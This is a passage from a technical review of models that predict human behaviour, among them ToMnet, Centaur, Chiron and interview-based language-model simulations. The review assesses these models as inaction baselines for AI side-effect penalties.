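The action losses are cross-entropies, so a loss of 1.12 corresponds to giving the agent's actual move a probability of about 33 percent, and 0.73 to about 48 percent. Knowing an agent's character helped most in predicting which object it would consume. In the last row, using another agent's history made the action predictions slightly worse than a uniform guess (a loss of 1.61), which is a risk for anyone who models individuals.

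ToMnet also separated the agents without memory into two groups the researchers hadn't known about. Agents in one group explored by following the wall on their right, and those in the other followed the wall on their left.

The test agents were new, but they came from the same training procedure as the first 120, started from different random numbers. Each set of 120 contained only 30 separately trained networks, each in four versions with the object colors switched. People differ from each other in many more ways than these agents did.

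### An object that moves out of sight

In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children, one person leaves an object somewhere and a second person moves it while the first is away. A child who understands false beliefs will expect the first person to look where they left it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test in the maze. An agent saw its favorite blue object, walked to the star, and would normally have turned back to the object. As the agent reached the star, the four objects sometimes swapped places. The swap made the agent much less likely to turn back when the blue object's old location was in view, but the agent turned back as usual when that location was out of view. ToMnet, which had the whole maze as input, predicted both patterns.

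The researchers then compared what agents did with and without a swap across many ordinary mazes, and ToMnet again got the general pattern right. This test is unusually close to what an impact penalty needs, because it checks the predicted difference between two branches that share a past. ToMnet's main error was to blur the edge of the agents' vision, so it predicted some reaction to swaps they couldn't see. An impact penalty with this error would penalize a robot for influencing a person who hadn't noticed anything.

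The results were similar when ToMnet was trained without any swaps. It had presumably learned that agents don't react to things outside their view, and applied this to a new kind of event. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a network can pick up the effects of false beliefs just by observing competent agents that can't see everything. They don't attribute this to the architecture, which they call very straightforward.

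Another version of ToMnet outputs an agent's beliefs about where each object is. To get the correct answers for training, the researchers gave the agents an extra output that reported their beliefs at every step. They doubt that the method will scale to the real world in its current form, because people reveal much less about what they believe.

### Towards human data

Rabinowitz and colleagues left the comparison with human judgments to future work. In *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied people searching for victims in a Minecraft world. Their networks predicted where a rescuer would go next and how the rescuer would prioritize victims. Because human data was limited, they trained the networks on a diverse set of artificial "faux human" agents and kept the human games for testing. They also had people make the same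 predictions as a baseline, although human observers can be wrong about a rescuer too. The approach depends on whether the artificial agents cover what real rescuers do. The random hidden rewards used in Overcooked had a similar limitation.

Later systems have adapted the three-part design. *ToMCAT* (2025) applies it to members of a team, and averages the summaries of past episodes instead of adding them. Averaging makes histories of different lengths easier to handle, but one episode gives the same result as five identical ones, so the average doesn't show how much evidence there is. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes Trait-ToM, which represents an agent's character through fast weights, temporary changes to the network's own connections. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to predict a partner's intentions in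 Overcooked, such as picking up an onion. The correct answers for training come from the game itself, so they are much easier to collect than correct answers about beliefs.

ToMnet's summaries don't have separate entries for beliefs and desires, so a designer can't change one and keep the other. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that lets a designer change them separately. It models simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, and it produces one list of how much the pedestrian likes each place and another of whether they believe each place is open. The part that predicts the destination receives only these lists and the pedestrian's current path.

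Suppose a pedestrian wants coffee and chooses among four cafés with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If they believe the first is closed, the simulator rescales the others to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. When Doering and colleagues edited the network's belief list to mark a place as closed, its predicted probability fell, though in a complex way. Replacing the pedestrian's desires shifted the predicted destinations to places that suited the new ones. The explicit lists have the advantage that someone can edit them, but they didn't clearly improve accuracy, since a network with the same training signals and no such bottleneck performed about as well.

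An inaction baseline could use this separation of beliefs from desires. If the colleague doesn't water the plant because she assumes the robot will, a baseline without the robot should remove that belief and keep her fondness for the plant. But the network needs the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires for training, and Doering and colleagues point out that no real dataset contains them. The network also infers that a pedestrian believes a place is closed partly from a recent drop in visits. With real people, the same drop could mean that the person no longer wants coffee.

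### A hand-written driver and a learned one

As with Boltzmann-rational planners, the argument for modeling minds is that a model with goals should cope better with new situations. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation in their 2019 paper *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction). What they call a theory of mind model has a hand-written structure. It assumes that a driver chooses the best plan for a reward made up of a few known features, such as staying in lane, making progress and keeping away from other cars, and it learns only the weights of those features from data. Their black-box alternative is a neural network that predicts the driver's plan directly. ToMnet would count as a black-box model in this comparison.

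The "human" driver was also a program. A robot car started behind it and earned the most reward by getting it to make room. When the program matched the theory-of-mind model exactly, that model needed about a hundredth as much data as the black box. The black box came close to the same reward only if it kept collecting new data while the robot drove. It never learned to pass from a fixed set of recordings.

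The researchers then changed the simulated driver in seven ways to break the model's assumptions.

| Simulated driver | Which model earned the robot more |
|---|---|
| Can't see cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind |
| Swerves away at the first sign of a lane change | Theory of mind |
| Dislikes having cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind |
| Accelerates and turns less sharply | Theory of mind |
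| Minds cars more in some directions than in others | Black box, after 900 samples |
| Plans only one step ahead | Black box, after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops in panic when a car gets close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

The first three rows are weak evidence of robustness, because the task hardly triggered those changes. For example, the cars started in the same lane, so the driver who swerves early had no reason to swerve. The last three rows show that a wrong structure hurts performance. With the short-sighted driver, the theory-of-mind model stopped improving after about 250 samples. More data couldn't help, because no choice of weights makes a far-sighted planner short-sighted.

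The next test gave more support to the argument for goals. The researchers used models trained on the original driver, without retraining, with each of the changed drivers. The theory-of-mind model earned more in all seven cases, including those where a retrained black box would have beaten it. So a model with the wrong structure can be the better choice in a new situation until there are data to retrain a black box, which may then do better.

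A revised version by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), under the same title, uses a new task and makes the result harder to interpret. They had realized that most wrong predictions in the first task still led to the right plan, because the driver moved out of the way in almost any prediction. In the new task, the robot starts ahead of the driver and has to change lanes to avoid two trucks. The robot does best by merging in front of the driver, who then slows down.

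Both models first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road, and made very similar predictions. But the theory-of-mind model included the driver's preference for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake for a merging car. The black box's training data contained no reactions to other cars, so it predicted almost none, and the robot using it waited and merged behind. Collecting more data while driving didn't help, because the robot never tried to merge in front and so never recorded how the driver would react. The black box caught up only when the researchers gave it examples from the best possible policy, and it then needed about ten times as much data.

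This time the black-box model didn't surpass the theory-of-mind model on any of the changed drivers, but better predictions were only part of the reason. With an aggressive driver, the theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front, which helped it later. Without that error, the robot's planner would have rejected the merge because it planned only a few steps ahead. An impact penalty can't benefit from this kind of luck. If the robot were penalized for slowing others down, the same wrong prediction would make the penalty too high.

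The most useful finding for an inaction baseline may be that the two models' predictions agreed for the driver alone on the road. If a designer has good records from before the robot arrived, a learned model may predict what people would do without the robot as well as a model with hand-written goals. Hand-written goals are more valuable when no such records exist, or when the robot has to predict how people would react to something it has never done. However, both versions of the study used simulated drivers and tasks in which the designers knew which features mattered.

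### Other people's rewards inside a penalty

Some side-effect methods include a model of others directly. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues add a term to the agent's reward when it finishes its task and leaves the environment in state s′:

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r is the agent's own reward and γ is the discount. Each V is a possible value function, which gives the reward somebody else can expect from that state onwards, and P(V) is the probability of that function. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's rewards count.

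V implicitly includes a model of human behavior, because the value people can expect depends on what they will do. If the colleague values a living plant at 10 but remembers to water it only 40 percent of the time, V is 4 with the corridor clear and 0 with the trolley in the way. The method takes the value functions and their probabilities as given. It also assumes that the others follow fixed policies and, in the basic version, act only after the agent has finished.

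This formula also rewards the agent for helping. A variant penalizes only harm by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If the colleague could expect 10 at the start, lowering this to 6 reduces the agent's reward by 4 (with γ and α₂ equal to 1), while raising it to 14 adds nothing. The agent can still do harm and then do just enough good to offset it. The starting state causes fewer problems as a baseline here than it usually does, because nobody else acts while the agent works. The experiments used a gridworld where workers share tools and a single factory key, with no human participants.

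In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) assume that other agents' rewards resemble their robot's own, so the method doesn't need to know them. The robot learns Q-values, which estimate its future reward for each action in each state. To estimate how well another agent is doing, the program swaps the two agents' positions and computes the Q-value of the robot's best action from there. It then averages this with the robot's own value, using a weight that sets how selfish the robot is.

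In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive, partly because a harmed cat left the room and was no longer a danger. The cat moved at random, but the method valued its position as if it would move as skillfully as the robot. The same assumption made self-play a poor model of human cooks, and here it made the cat seem less at risk than it was. In a second test, a robot shared batteries with a "human" that was another program. The researchers expect the projection to work for some rewards, such as avoiding physical harm, but not for those specific to one agent or task. For example, a robot that never drinks coffee would assign no loss to blocking the espresso machine.

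*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines projection with the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent learns Q-values for many random reward functions, as in attainable utility. It uses them to compare an action with doing nothing, and average losses from its own position count as a side-effect penalty. The agent makes the same comparison from the other person's position, where average gains earn a bonus. The method assumes that others fare as the agent would in the same position, even if their tasks differ.

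The test comes from a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal in a small grid with vats, some of which hold a trapped "human". The agent can also get trapped in a vat, so it can learn from experience that being in one is bad. In the simplest maze with nobody trapped, 99 percent of the vats stayed intact, compared with 4 percent for an agent that pursued only the goal. In the four mazes with a trapped figure, the agent using the full method rescued the figure at least 99.5 percent of the time. With the penalty alone, the rate was at most 0.3 percent, because the figure is also trapped in the baseline, so the penalty counts smashing the vat only as damage.

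Again, no person took part. The trapped figure never moves, and the agent doesn't infer any goals or beliefs from the figure's behavior, so this theory of mind is much more limited than ToMnet's. In the agent's own experience, nobody who enters a vat gets out, so it would smash the vat to rescue even a person who was about to climb out unaided.

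## Centaur: a language model trained on psychology experiments

ToMnet learned about agents in one kind of maze, and the Overcooked clones and Maia each learned a single game. A designer who needs a baseline for an office would prefer a model that already covers many kinds of situations. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one by training a language model on 160 psychology experiments. They named it Centaur and claim it can predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment someone can describe in words.

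### Ten million choices as text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Binz and colleagues picked experiments with public records of every trial and rewrote each one by hand as text. Each text contains one participant's whole session. Many of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, as if playing slot machines. Others test memory, planning or learning from examples. In one, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens and have to learn which grow best in each. The transcript starts with the instructions and then gives, for every trial, the garden, the tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed and the resulting points.

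The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + α · XL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y its output and W the original matrix. L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices that training adjusts, and α sets the size of the correction. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ have 8,000 each. In total, the added matrices have 0.15 percent as many numbers as the original model. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

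Training minimized cross-entropy only on the words that record a participant's response, so Centaur learned to predict what people chose rather than the instructions or rewards. This is behavioral cloning with text as the state. Centaur's input includes everything that has happened in the session so far, unlike the input to the Overcooked clones.

However, the text differs from what the participants saw. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that the original experiments could include pictures and precise timing. In one of them, the Go/No-Go task, people have to respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. Psych-101 has about 150,000 trials of this task from 463 participants, but Centaur was given only text descriptions of them. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their format favors experiments that can be described in words. They add that the participants came largely from Western,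 educated and rich societies, and that the transcripts leave out information such as age or personality.

### New participants and new tasks

For the main test, the researchers trained on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 conventional models from psychology and statistics, each designed for a particular kind of task. Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives cross-entropy, where lower is better.

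| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 | The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Questions from a law school admission test | The whole domain of logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, and a loss of 0.56 to about 57 percent. Centaur beat the conventional models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model.

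The magic carpet task replaced spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure with magic carpets, but kept the same structure. Maggie's farm changed the structure slightly by offering three options, since Psych-101 already has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three. The logical reasoning task differed most from the training data. Centaur clearly improved on Llama in that task, but with no conventional model for comparison, it's hard to tell how good its loss of 1.65 is. The researchers also report that Centaur did well on six other new tasks, including moral decisions and economic games, while smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent.

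These tests put the conventional models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, but here each model had a single set of parameters for everybody. For the new tasks, the researchers took the parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. On Maggie's farm, this gave a loss of 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing uniformly among three options. The comparison is a fair test of what each model can do without new data, but the conventional models were easy to beat.

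### Running without a person's choices

In all of these tests, Centaur predicted each choice given the person's real earlier choices. Those choices aren't available for a baseline, because the session it describes never took place. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own output. They call this an open-loop simulation (a closed-loop test in this report's terms) and consider it a much stronger test.

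The first test was the horizon task, in which a player chooses between two slot machines. The player makes four choices as instructed and then either one or six free ones. With six free choices left, it makes sense to try the less familiar machine first. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, which are equivalent within a three-point margin. Centaur also favored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. In the two-step task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, while others work out where each spaceship usually goes. Centaur's simulated players included both types, as well as players who mixed the two strategies. This is encouraging because the clones in Overcooked covered only a narrow part of the range of human behavior.

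A third test used a game in which people predict the moves of either another person or an artificial agent. People predict human moves more accurately, and so did Centaur, which was right 64 percent of the time for human moves and 35 percent for the agent's.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compared prediction and simulation on three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. Their starting point was that a model can predict choices well but be useless at generating them on its own. Suppose a player repeats their last choice 95 percent of the time and switches only when the rewards change. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. But when it generates its own choices, it switches at random about once every 20 trials, regardless of the rewards.

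In their first task, one machine paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. The comparison player was a program using the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning. After each trial, it moved its estimate of the chosen machine's value halfway towards the reward, which was 0 or 1. It then chose each machine with probability proportional to exp(2.5 · value). If its estimates before the swap are 0.8 and 0.2, it picks the first machine 82 percent of the time. Three plays of that machine without a reward lower its estimate to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1, and the probability of picking it to 62, 50 and then 44 percent.

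Centaur predicted this program's choices better than Llama did. But when each model played alone, Llama's switch to the other machine looked more like the program's. Some of Centaur's simulated players never switched, and others seemed to choose at random throughout. The extra training improved the predictions but made the simulation worse. The result would be stronger if the models had been compared with people rather than a program, and if the task had swapped the machines several times, as the version in Psych-101 did.

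The second task was the horizon task again, this time with data from 31 people. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the conventional model. But when it played the game itself, it did not respond as people do to having six choices left instead of one, and its choices did not improve over the game the way people's do. This can be consistent with the earlier result because the two teams measured different things. A player can earn the right total and favor unfamiliar machines without considering how many choices remain. For a baseline, the response to the number of remaining choices matters more, because that number is part of the situation.

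The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was new to Centaur. Players have to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people did, and the conventional model was better at both prediction and simulation.

Simulated participants can still be useful for simpler questions. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, and Centaur supplied 25 synthetic participants for each. The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten held-out human experiments and report that theories from simulated data can generalize to people. The simulated participants chose between pairs of options in an order fixed beforehand, so, unlike in most environments where a baseline is needed, an early mistake couldn't change what came later.

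### Taking the instructions away

Another critique, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025), removed the crucial information from the instructions to test what Centaur's predictions depend on. Centaur still did much better than the conventional models, but it might have inferred the task from the rest of the transcript.

Liu and Ding (2025) therefore went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions. In another, they replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, whatever else the text said. In the last, they deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving only a string of letters.

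Centaur still beat the conventional models on all four tasks when given no instructions or the false ones, and on two when given only the string of letters. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate, and does not truly understand instructions.

Centaur did significantly better on every task with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, although press reports sometimes gave the impression that the changes made no difference. So it does use the task description, but it keeps much of its advantage over the conventional models without it.

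The false instruction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict which key the person in the transcript pressed. If that person has pressed other keys twenty times despite an order to press J, the best prediction is that they will keep ignoring the order. The fair test would be the first choice, before the model has any behavior to learn from. The string of letters is stronger evidence, because if a model can beat the conventional ones without knowing what the task is, beating them does little to show that it has understood the task.

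Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* asked the Centaur team about these findings but received no response before publication. Namazova and colleagues do thank Binz for feedback on how to use and evaluate the model. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, an outside researcher, told Live Science that the broader research program is still viable, because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and the model still performed best with the intact text. But he thought they had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

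Another criticism, made in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, is that the model lacks the most basic human limits, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave implausibly. Critics quoted by Science (2025) tested its memory and reaction time. According to ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), which reproduces part of that report, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and to respond in one millisecond. In the corridor, a simulated colleague with such a memory would never forget the plant, so the robot would get a penalty for watering that the real colleague might not have done.

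Much of the debate is about whether Centaur is a theory of the mind, which it doesn't need to be to serve as a baseline. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that matches human behavior also matches the mechanisms behind it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, accepts that such models predict choices but notes that they could do so from correlations, without recovering the preferences or habits behind those choices. This becomes a practical problem when the situation changes. The two models of the coffee drinker fitted her behavior equally well with the robot in the way but gave very different predictions without it.

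### When the trolley goes

Suppose a narrow trolley has stood in the corridor for 20 mornings, and the colleague has squeezed past it to water the plant on six of them. With the corridor clear, she would water the plant 90 percent of the time. A model that uses only her past choices predicts 30 percent for the next morning, whether the text describes the trolley as still there or moved. No constant prediction would fit the 20 recorded mornings better. But if the trolley has been moved, using this model for the baseline gives a penalty of 3 for parking, when the true figure is 9. Since parking is worth 6 to the robot, it parks.

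The usual tests for new situations would barely reveal this. Suppose the researchers clear the corridor for 100 mornings and feed the model her real choices as they go. It predicts 30 percent for the first five mornings, then correctly predicts 90 percent for the rest. Its average loss is 0.36, while a model that was right from the first morning would get 0.33. This gap is smaller than the one between Centaur and Llama in any of the tests above.

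Centaur's results on magic carpets and Maggie's farm have this limitation, because they show only that it can predict people in a task it hasn't seen when given what those people have already done in it. An inaction baseline requires predicting the first morning and every later one without any real choices to correct the predictions. A better test would score only the trials just after a change, or run the model alone through the change, as Namazova and colleagues did. A model could also predict the first morning correctly from general knowledge, because its underlying language model was trained on a lot of text about people and obstacles. The intact instructions did improve Centaur's predictions, so it probably uses some of this knowledge.

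### The same person in another task

Psych-101 doesn't link the same person's results in different experiments, so Centaur could not learn how somebody's behavior in one situation relates to their behavior in another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected data that include these links. They recruited people online in the United States and gave each person six tasks, three from each of two categories. There were four categories in all: bandits, trade-offs such as those involving risk or delay, learning the structure of a problem, and social choices such as sharing money. The public data contain 261,551 decisions by 591 people.

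The Cross-Centaur model receives a description of one task, a participant's record in it and a description of a second task, then predicts the same person's choices in the second task. A baseline requires a similar prediction when the AI has observed somebody under one set of conditions and has to say what they would do under another.

Cross-Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than Centaur did in every comparison. When the second task was a trade-off and the first came from another category, the loss fell from 0.80 to 0.72, which raises the typical probability of the person's actual choice from 45 to 49 percent. For bandits, the loss fell from 0.83 to 0.79. Asano and colleagues found that the gains depended on giving the model the right person's record. Similarly, ToMnet's predictions got worse when its researchers shuffled the histories. People seem to carry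 tendencies from task to task, but the effect on any one choice is modest.

The same results cast some doubt on how far Centaur generalizes. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model with no training on human choices, predicted people better than Centaur in every comparison outside the bandit category. Asano and colleagues averaged Centaur's results over three training runs, so these figures don't come from the single published model. Still, they suggest that training on Psych-101 helps mainly with tasks like the ones it contains. Telling Qwen to reason before answering made its predictions considerably worse, in some cases nearly doubling the loss.

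Cross-Centaur also receives the person's real earlier choices in the second task when it predicts each later one. Its scores therefore reflect both what it inferred from the first task and what it learned during the second. Only the inferences from the first task would be available to a baseline.

### Predicting what a change does

Social scientists measure the effect of a change by showing two groups of people different versions of a situation and comparing their average responses. They are asking the interventional question from the corridor example about a population. A model that could predict such effects would be directly useful for a penalty, even if it often mispredicted individuals' responses.

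*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes findings on ordinary language models. The models often get the direction of an effect right but exaggerate its standardized size (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). They also tend to predict effects where people show none (Cui and colleagues, 2025). The second error is worse for a penalty. If the exaggeration were constant, the designer could compensate by lowering the weight β, but no value of β helps when the model penalizes the agent for something that makes no difference to anyone.

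Standardized effect size usually means Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If a change raises people's average rating from 4.0 to 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.25, d is 0.4. Simulated people tend to give answers that are too similar, which inflates d. If their averages are correct but their standard deviation is 0.25, d is 2.

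Ye and colleagues trained their own model, Chiron, on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 experiments, and kept another 15 experiments for testing. Participants' individual answers from experiments are rarely public, so the researchers generated virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects.

On the test experiments, Chiron got the direction right in 38 of 42 comparisons (90.5 percent). Its average error in d was 0.22, measured on 25 effects from eight studies, while the errors of leading language models ranged from 1.25 to 3.90. This is a large improvement, but 0.22 is about what psychologists conventionally call a small effect, so Chiron can't reliably distinguish a small effect from none. Some of the improvement must also come from predicting the spread better. A penalty based on expected outcomes uses the raw difference between the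 averages, and a lower error in d doesn't show how much better Chiron predicts that difference.

The virtual respondents are also limited, because published averages and standard deviations don't fully show how answers are distributed. On a five-point scale, a group in which half the people answer 2 and half answer 4 has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. So does a group in which three-quarters answer 3 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5. A designer who wants to know whether an AI system would hurt a few people badly needs to tell these groups apart.

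Given part of what is known about an individual, Chiron can also predict their remaining answers. It was right 50.4 percent of the time across 29 domains, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 percent for the leading language models. The headline improvement of up to 28.4 percent is over the weakest of those models, and the improvement over the strongest is about 21 percent. Four of the domains were not in this part of the training.

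The domains are very different from a record of what somebody does all day, though. Twenty-three of the 29 are surveys of personality or attitudes, so the "behavior" is mostly an answer to another question on a form. In the experiments, participants similarly read about a scenario, often set at work, and rate or choose a response. Chiron might predict quite accurately how a trolley in the corridor changes the share of employees who say they would water the plant, but finding out whether they would actually squeeze past it takes records of what people did.

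## Language models standing in for particular people and whole sessions

A designer could model a particular colleague by interviewing her for two hours and giving the transcript to a language model. This simulator doesn't need records of what she does in the corridor, as a clone would, or extra training, as Centaur does. Researchers have tested this method on about a thousand people and found that it predicts their opinions much better than their choices.

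### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 people in the United States for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer asked them about their childhood, work, health, money and politics, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. To predict how a participant would answer elsewhere, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

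The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent they were. The main score takes this into account:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model matched / share of answers the person repeated

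The 2024 version used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Its simulations matched 68.9 percent of the participants' survey answers. The participants repeated 81.3 percent of their own answers when they took the survey again, so the score, which is the first percentage divided by the second, was 0.85.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would score about 0.44, and a simulation given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71. A model can also score above 1 without being a good copy, because always predicting someone's more likely answer can match them more often than they match themselves. In the chess example, the top move matched 80 percent of the recorded moves and a sampled move matched 68 percent, which would give a score of 1.18. The GPT-4o simulations scored slightly above 1 on a few questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked.

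In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and reran the tests with Claude Opus 5.5, released that September. Each cell below gives the result for GPT-4o first and Opus 5.5 second.

| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched | Correlation on personality | Correlation on games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 56%, 60% | 0.60, 0.73 | 0.45, 0.56 |
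| Interview | 66%, 69% | 0.77, 0.83 | 0.51, 0.48 |
| Interview and other test answers | 68%, 73% | 0.76, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.45 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 80% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The newer model was better at surveys and personality, and so were simulations with more information. Neither helped reliably with the games.

The transcripts explain part of this. Opus 5.5 read the interviews of 200 participants and judged that participants stated the answer to about a tenth of the survey questions and stated or implied it for 41 percent. An answer is implied when, for example, someone has been on disability for 17 years and so presumably has no supervisor at work. No participant stated what they would do in the games, and there was a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases.

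A conventional statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to each survey question, was right 72.6 percent of the time, about as often as the best simulations. But it needs a few hundred people who have already answered the question. The simulations are attractive for a baseline mainly because they don't need those answers.

### What the games measured

The games are the part of this study closest to everyday behavior, because the choices affected how much money people took home. In the dictator game, for instance, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else.

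The correlations for the games compare one person's choices across all five games, so they can look decent even if a model predicts only which games lead people to give more money. When the researchers tested within each game whether the simulations predicted who would give more, the interview-based ones had an average correlation of only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between the participants' own choices two weeks apart.

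Using two-hour interviews, one of the strongest models of 2026 predicted people's real choices with an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave the same error.

The simulations' choices were also too close to those that would earn the player the most money. In the trust game, people sent their partner 68 percent of their money, while simulations given interviews and test answers sent 52 percent. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model from 2026, on the participants' own responses. The fine-tuned model reduced its average error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, but it was too generous in the trust game, sending 90 percent.

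The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This seems plausible for the colleague too. She might sincerely say she looks after the plant, even if she forgets it every other day.

### The right average for the wrong people

Four colleagues each have a plant, and a robot has to park in front of one of the plants for ten days. A simulator predicts how often each colleague would have watered their plant if the robot hadn't been there.

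| Colleague | Real waterings in ten days | Simulated waterings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 8 | 5 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The simulator gets the average exactly right, but its predictions for individuals are off by 4.5 waterings on average, while predicting 5 for everyone would be off by 4. If the robot's penalty depends on the number of waterings it prevents, it will park in front of the fourth plant, where it does the most harm. If the robot had to block all four plants or none, the same simulator would give the right penalty.

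Language models can be quite accurate about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted shares. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of people choose three answers and the model predicts 45, 33 and 22 percent, the distance is 0.05. On new survey questions, the average distance was 0.033 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.037 for Opus 5 (July 2026), and 0.047 for a smaller specialized model that runs on a laptop.

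The specialized model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84 percent of the time, slightly more often than either Claude model. These are good results for opinions. But in a separate comparison on held-out questions, its distance was 0.045, compared with 0.056 from just using the national figure. A low distance can therefore result as much from the groups being similar as from the model predicting their differences well.

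### Simulated people are too alike

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their twins in 19 studies. The twins used language models from 2025 and detailed answers from each person, but the correlation between people's responses and their twins' was only about 0.2. When scored on how close their answers were to the person's, the twins were about 75 percent accurate, no better than simulations given only demographics. An answer near the middle of the scale is never far off, so a simulator can score well on closeness while predicting little about how people differ from one another.

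Park and colleagues tested whether their own simulations with Opus 5.5 resembled the actual person or nobody in particular. Simulations given only demographics agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular on 75 percent of the answers, and with the actual person on 61 percent. Simulations given interviews and test answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64 percent and with the actual person on 73 percent, so the extra information made them more individual.

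The simulated people were still too alike. The standard deviation of their responses was 87 percent of the human value in the survey and 55 percent in the games. Their attitudes also followed their political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. People who vote for one party but disagree with it about guns, for example, would be underrepresented.

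Newer models don't necessarily reproduce more of the variation between people. Interview-based simulations with Opus 5.5 were more accurate than those with GPT-4o, but their survey answers had 84 percent of the human spread, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4o. The Opus 5.5 simulations also varied less between runs than people did when asked again. Two runs agreed on 96 percent of the survey answers and 89 percent of the game choices, while people repeated 80 percent of their own survey answers and 53 percent of their game choices. With GPT-4o, the simulations were about as consistent on the survey as people were.

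When used in a baseline, simulations this consistent have the same problem as a clone that always takes its top action. Averaging over many rollouts doesn't help if they are nearly identical.

Uniform simulations can also exaggerate the effect of a change. One of the five experiments tested how people's own power affects their trust in others and found a modest difference, roughly equivalent to 50 versus 66 percent. When Opus 5.5 simulated people from their demographics alone, all 513 in one condition chose the same option, compared with only one of 539 in the other.

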